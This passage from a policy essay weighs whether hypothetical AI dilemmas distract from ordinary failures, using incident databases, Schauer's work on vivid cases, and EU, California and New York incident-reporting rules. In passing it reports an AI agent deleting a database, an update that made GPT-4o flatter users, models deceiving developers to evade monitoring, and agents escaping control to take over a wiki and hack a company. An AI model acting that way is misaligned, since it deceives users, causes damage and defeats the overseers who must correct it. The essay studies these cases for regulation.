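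Specification errors are more likely to be missed at the second filter, recognising that AI was involved. The people harmed may see an unfair policy or bad luck rather than a failure. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not widely spoken, that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Robodebt is in the AI Incident Database, but it sent false debts to hundreds of thousands of people and led to a royal commission. A similar formula that overcharged a few thousand customers by $20 each might never have been discovered.

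If such a case does get in, the available labels may not describe it well. Paeth and colleagues explain that one of the database's main sets of labels covers technical causes, so it fits badly when a system causes harm without a technical fault. Harm spread across society is also hard to record because there may be no individual victim. Their example is a study which found that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say which of those viewers were harmed, or when. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, editors could identify many victims but not when the incident began or ended, and they had to decide whether to record the ruin of thousands of families as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

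Nobody knows how many cases are missing. Some companies may retrain their models often enough to correct drift before it hurts anyone, and so have nothing to report. To find out, someone would have to check outputs that nobody has complained about. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a way to do this in radiology, where software may soon clear some X-rays without a doctor seeing them. Radiologists would re-read a random sample of the images the software had labelled normal. The article argues that waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

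The databases, like the dilemma cases, therefore work best for harm that happens at a single moment to an identifiable victim. The Moral Machine's scenario begins when the brakes fail, and a typical incident begins when somebody is hit, cheated or humiliated. Neither format suits a gradual loss of accuracy across thousands of patients. A hypothetical can still describe such a loss, as the fever alarm example does, but a database can't include one until somebody notices it.

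## Whether hypothetical dilemmas draw attention away from ordinary failures

Some critics think that dilemma cases distract people from slow failures like these, and from ordinary failures in general. Barbara Fried's worry about tragic dilemmas is one version of this misdirection claim, which can mean three things. Dilemmas might make the public less concerned about ordinary failures, take up time that scholars would otherwise have spent on those failures, or lead legislators to write rules for rare choices and neglect common faults.

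Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a professor could study trolley cases that no legislator reads about. All three also depend on what people would have done without the dilemma. The Moral Machine's 40 million answers show that the dilemma was popular, but most respondents would probably not have spent that time reading about brake maintenance instead.

### Why a vivid case might mislead

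*Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006), an article about judges, gives the best account of how misdirection could work. Judges in common-law countries make rules while deciding disputes, and lawyers usually consider this an advantage because a real dispute shows how a rule would work in practice. Schauer suspects that making rules this way often does more harm than good. A rule covers many future cases, so a judge who makes one has to imagine those cases, and the case in the courtroom is a poor guide to them unless it happens to be typical.

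Schauer relies on psychological research showing that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a tendency called the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance for the next ten years, for example, will expect more hurricanes if there was one last week. The first example people consider also biases their later estimates towards it, even when they know about the effect. Judges face the further pressure of having to decide the case, and they want the right result for the people in front of them.

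One of Schauer's examples is the "actual malice" rule, which Mark Walters failed to satisfy when he sued OpenAI. The US Supreme Court created the rule in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The plaintiff, a powerful Alabama official, had won the kind of judgment that threatened the civil rights movement. Schauer doubts that the court would have protected the press so strongly in a less dramatic case, though he does not say the rule is wrong. He notes that no other country adopted it in the next forty years.

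A dilemma case could have a similar effect on its readers. Someone who has watched a driverless car choose its victims 13 times may start to think such choices are a typical problem for these cars. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made much the same point about superintelligence. Thought experiments are vivid and easy to talk about, but they don't necessarily show where the greatest risk lies.

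However, Schauer's argument applies at least as much to vivid real incidents. Legislators often act after a disaster, as with Megan's Law, an American statute on sex offenders named after a murdered seven-year-old. *The Trouble with Cases* extends the argument to regulation in general, because regulators increasingly make rules after notorious and often unrepresentative events. Schauer accepts that imagined examples can mislead too, but suspects that real ones mislead more, because real people and facts are harder to disregard. He offers this only as a hypothesis for others to test.

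If he is right, a legislator who has just read about Elaine Herzberg's death may be more likely to write a bad rule than one who has just read about the trolley problem. For example, a rule that cars must recognise people pushing bicycles across the road would not have helped the woman whom Cruise's robotaxi dragged.

Schauer's evidence is a handful of court decisions, which he admits may be unrepresentative. A reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds him very persuasive on the risks but perhaps too severe on the common law as a whole. Schauer plausibly explains how attention could be misdirected, but he doesn't measure how often this happens.

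### Assuming that the AI works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debate can also miss ordinary failures because scholars and policymakers tend to assume that AI systems work, when many do not. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

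Assuming that an AI tool works affects which questions people ask about it. Someone who assumes that a hiring tool picks good candidates will go straight to whether it picks them fairly. According to Raji and colleagues, audits of these tools concentrate on a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely mention whether anyone has checked that the tools' predictions are valid. Suppose a tool ignores the applications and picks one in ten men and one in ten women at random. It passes the test because the two rates are equal, even though its selections have nothing to do with who would do the job well.

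This criticism fits hypothetical cases better when they assume that the AI works. The Moral Machine's car can tell an executive from a homeless person, Hallevy's robot recognises a man and works out how to remove him, and the literal enforcer never misreads a number. But in Price and colleagues' scheme the AI's advice is wrong in half of the scenarios, and Volokh's case begins with a chatbot's false statement, because both are about who should pay when AI fails.

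Raji and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines. Few of the guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised, and those on preventing harm mainly addressed malicious use of AI that works. Raji and colleagues also sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed after release, or could not do what the seller had promised.

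These sources are good evidence that such failures exist and that the guidelines neglected them, but they do not show that dilemmas caused the neglect. Raji and colleagues trace the assumption partly to companies' marketing, which critics of AI then repeat when they warn about its powers. Their own list of failures also largely omits systemic ones, because they concentrated on faults in the technology and set aside harm that came from its surroundings.

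Part of the paper is also out of date. It was published in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and called fears of losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature". AI systems have since become far more capable, and European officials now have to deal with real incidents involving agents. The advice to check first whether a system does its job is still good, since hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis alarm and then found that it worked poorly.

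### Whether the public worries less

The best experimental evidence on distraction is about warnings of human extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes, mainly on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

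Headlines about AI causing human extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and people in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the rating went up slightly. The drop may well have been due to chance, though a small effect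 is still possible.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about dilemmas, because they tested extinction narratives rather than trolley problems, robot criminals or other legal hypotheticals. They also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. People rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A parliamentary committee has limited time, so spending more of it on one risk leaves less for others.

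A closer test would give one group a set of Moral Machine scenarios, a second group an account of the Tempe crash, and a third group nothing. Each participant would then divide 100 hours of a road-safety committee's time among topics such as sensors, staffing, testing and choices between victims. If the first group gave fewer hours to staffing than the third, that would be direct evidence that the scenarios misdirect attention. If the second group gave most of its hours to jaywalkers, that would support Schauer's suspicion about real cases.

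Other research suggests that abstract catastrophes do not hold the public's attention particularly well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

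Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, and a rise in searches does not prove what caused it. But their advice closely follows Schauer's reasoning. They recommend vivid stories of present harm because they work through the availability heuristic, and they acknowledge that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. Schauer thinks this effect can undermine good rules, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues see it as a chance to get rules made at all.

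### How to tell whether scholars are distracted

Public opinion shows little about how legal scholars spend their time. A researcher could study that directly by taking a random sample of law articles about AI published since 2012. Two people would independently record whether each article's main example is invented or documented, whether the AI in it works as intended, and which failure modes the article discusses. If the misdirection claim is right, work on drift, specification errors and systemic failure should have grown more slowly after the Moral Machine results came out in 2018 than earlier trends would predict.

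Even that would leave some doubt, because many other things changed in those years. Someone who writes about trolley problems might otherwise have written about another philosophical puzzle rather than hospital alarms. The researcher would therefore also have to follow individual authors to see whether those who begin with a hypothetical later move on to ordinary failures.

Some scholars have moved beyond hypothetical dilemmas. Price and Cohen turned to hospitals and software vendors, and Krügel and Uhl turned to a car's position in its lane. But later experiments on medical liability still focused on the doctor's decision.

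Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam's account of Kenji Urada's death is the clearest example of misdirection, but Hallevy's story misled them because he presented it as history, not as a hypothetical. A few examples like these can't show what is typical of the field.

### What companies have to report

The content of the law is easier to examine. Rules on reporting incidents are especially useful because they show which failures legislators thought regulators should hear about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules.

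The EU's AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, companies must report infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within ten and most other cases within 15. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

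California's law, known as SB 53, covers only the developers of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers:

- death or injury caused by someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour);
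- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. An earlier version set thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

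The table applies these definitions to some recorded failures, as if each had happened today where the law applies. It covers only the definitions, not the separate rules that often apply to cars and medical devices.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" in California or New York |
|---|---|---|
| The death in Tempe | Yes | No, since no frontier model was involved |
| Robodebt's false debts | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights, if the software counts as AI | No |
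| Sepsis cases that Epic's alarm missed | Only if someone can show that the alarm led to serious harm | No |
| The database that Replit's agent deleted | Only if lost data counts as serious harm to property | No, since nobody was hurt |
| The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | Not by itself | No |
| An advanced model that evades its developer's monitoring but harms nobody | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

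The two American laws cover none of the five recorded failures, but they do cover the last event, which resembles a thought experiment. This is weaker evidence for the misdirection claim than it first appears, because other rules already apply to several of the five. California suspended Cruise's permits without relying on SB 53, and American regulators have collected reports about faulty medical devices for years. Legislators may have written the new laws for dangers that the old ones did not cover. The hypotheticals behind SB 53 also seem to be catastrophes, not dilemmas, since none of its four categories involves choosing between victims.

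The European definition covers more ordinary failures, but only when somebody can connect a serious harm to the system. Drift is difficult to connect to a harm, for the same reasons that keep it out of the databases. Even a reported incident may never become public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the American laws do not require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such.

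### Who delayed the European rules

Better evidence of misdirection would be legislators weakening a rule about ordinary failures while attending to extreme ones. The EU came close to this in 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation postponed the main requirements for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. These requirements include risk management, data checks and human oversight, and they apply to uses such as recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems may have little practical effect before these dates.

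Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty too applies from December 2027. Such a duty might have made Australian officials examine income averaging before sending the first letter.

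Meanwhile, the European Commission has been questioning the makers of frontier models about safety incidents. So the rules for everyday systems are delayed while those for the most powerful models are in use, as the misdirection claim would predict. But the stated reasons for the delay did not involve dilemmas or extinction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the language around it as "simplification", "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the EU postponed the rules without fixing this. In this case, worries about cost seem to have delayed rules on ordinary failures more than any thought experiment did.

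Two other examples count against the claim. Germany addressed the trolley problem in its driving law and regulated routine operation in the same act. In the United States, leading AI researchers and executives warned in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, but President Biden's executive order that October still dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. Neither example shows what policymakers would have done if nobody had raised the extreme cases, but both make it hard to argue that attention to extreme cases always displaces attention to ordinary failures.

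### Harms that have not happened yet

Defenders of hypothetical cases can reply that incident records contain only what has already happened. A regulator who relied on them alone would prepare only for kinds of accident that had already occurred. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The editorial's advice would be sound if future risks were certain to resemble current ones, but somebody has to imagine new kinds of risk before anyone can prepare for them. The more severe a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be to justify preparing for it.

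The reply also shows a limit of Schauer's advice that judges wait until they have seen several cases before making a broad rule, or decide the first one narrowly. This works well for disputes over jaywalkers or hiring tools, where the early cases are bad but society can learn from them, but it fails if the first case could be catastrophic or its damage irreversible.

European legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, when AI agents escaping their developers' control were still mostly hypothetical. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a disused German wiki. By November, the EU's technology chief was warning that there were likely to be more incidents like the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many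 incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies have changed. If legislators had waited for the first case, the Commission might have had to rely on the companies to provide this information voluntarily.

The wiki episode also shows how hard it is to define an incident in advance. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the episode does not obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and a wiki full of agents' messages hardly counts as serious property damage. OpenAI may have found it easier to report a doubtful case because it has signed a voluntary code of practice under which reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

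The same code uses near misses, which the Act never mentions. Companies that sign it must reassess their safety measures if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This is a practical way to connect hypothetical cases with records. Someone imagines a failure, the company works out its early signs, and near misses then provide some evidence of whether the failure is getting closer. The code also suggests monitoring public forums for patterns of use, which Hennis thinks could have revealed what was happening on the wiki.

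The argument from unprecedented harm justifies imagining new kinds of harm, but deaths in car crashes are not new, so it gives little support to the driverless-car dilemma. It also gives no way to choose which imagined harms deserve attention. Regulators have to choose, because people can invent catastrophes much faster than they can prepare for them, and they can't base that choice on how compelling a story is, since that is not evidence that the catastrophe is likely.

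But the argument also applies to ordinary failures, because each of them had a first case. Australian officials could not have learned about Robodebt from any database before it began. They could have found the error just by imagining a worker who earned all her pay in half the year, and government lawyers first raised doubts before there were any victims.
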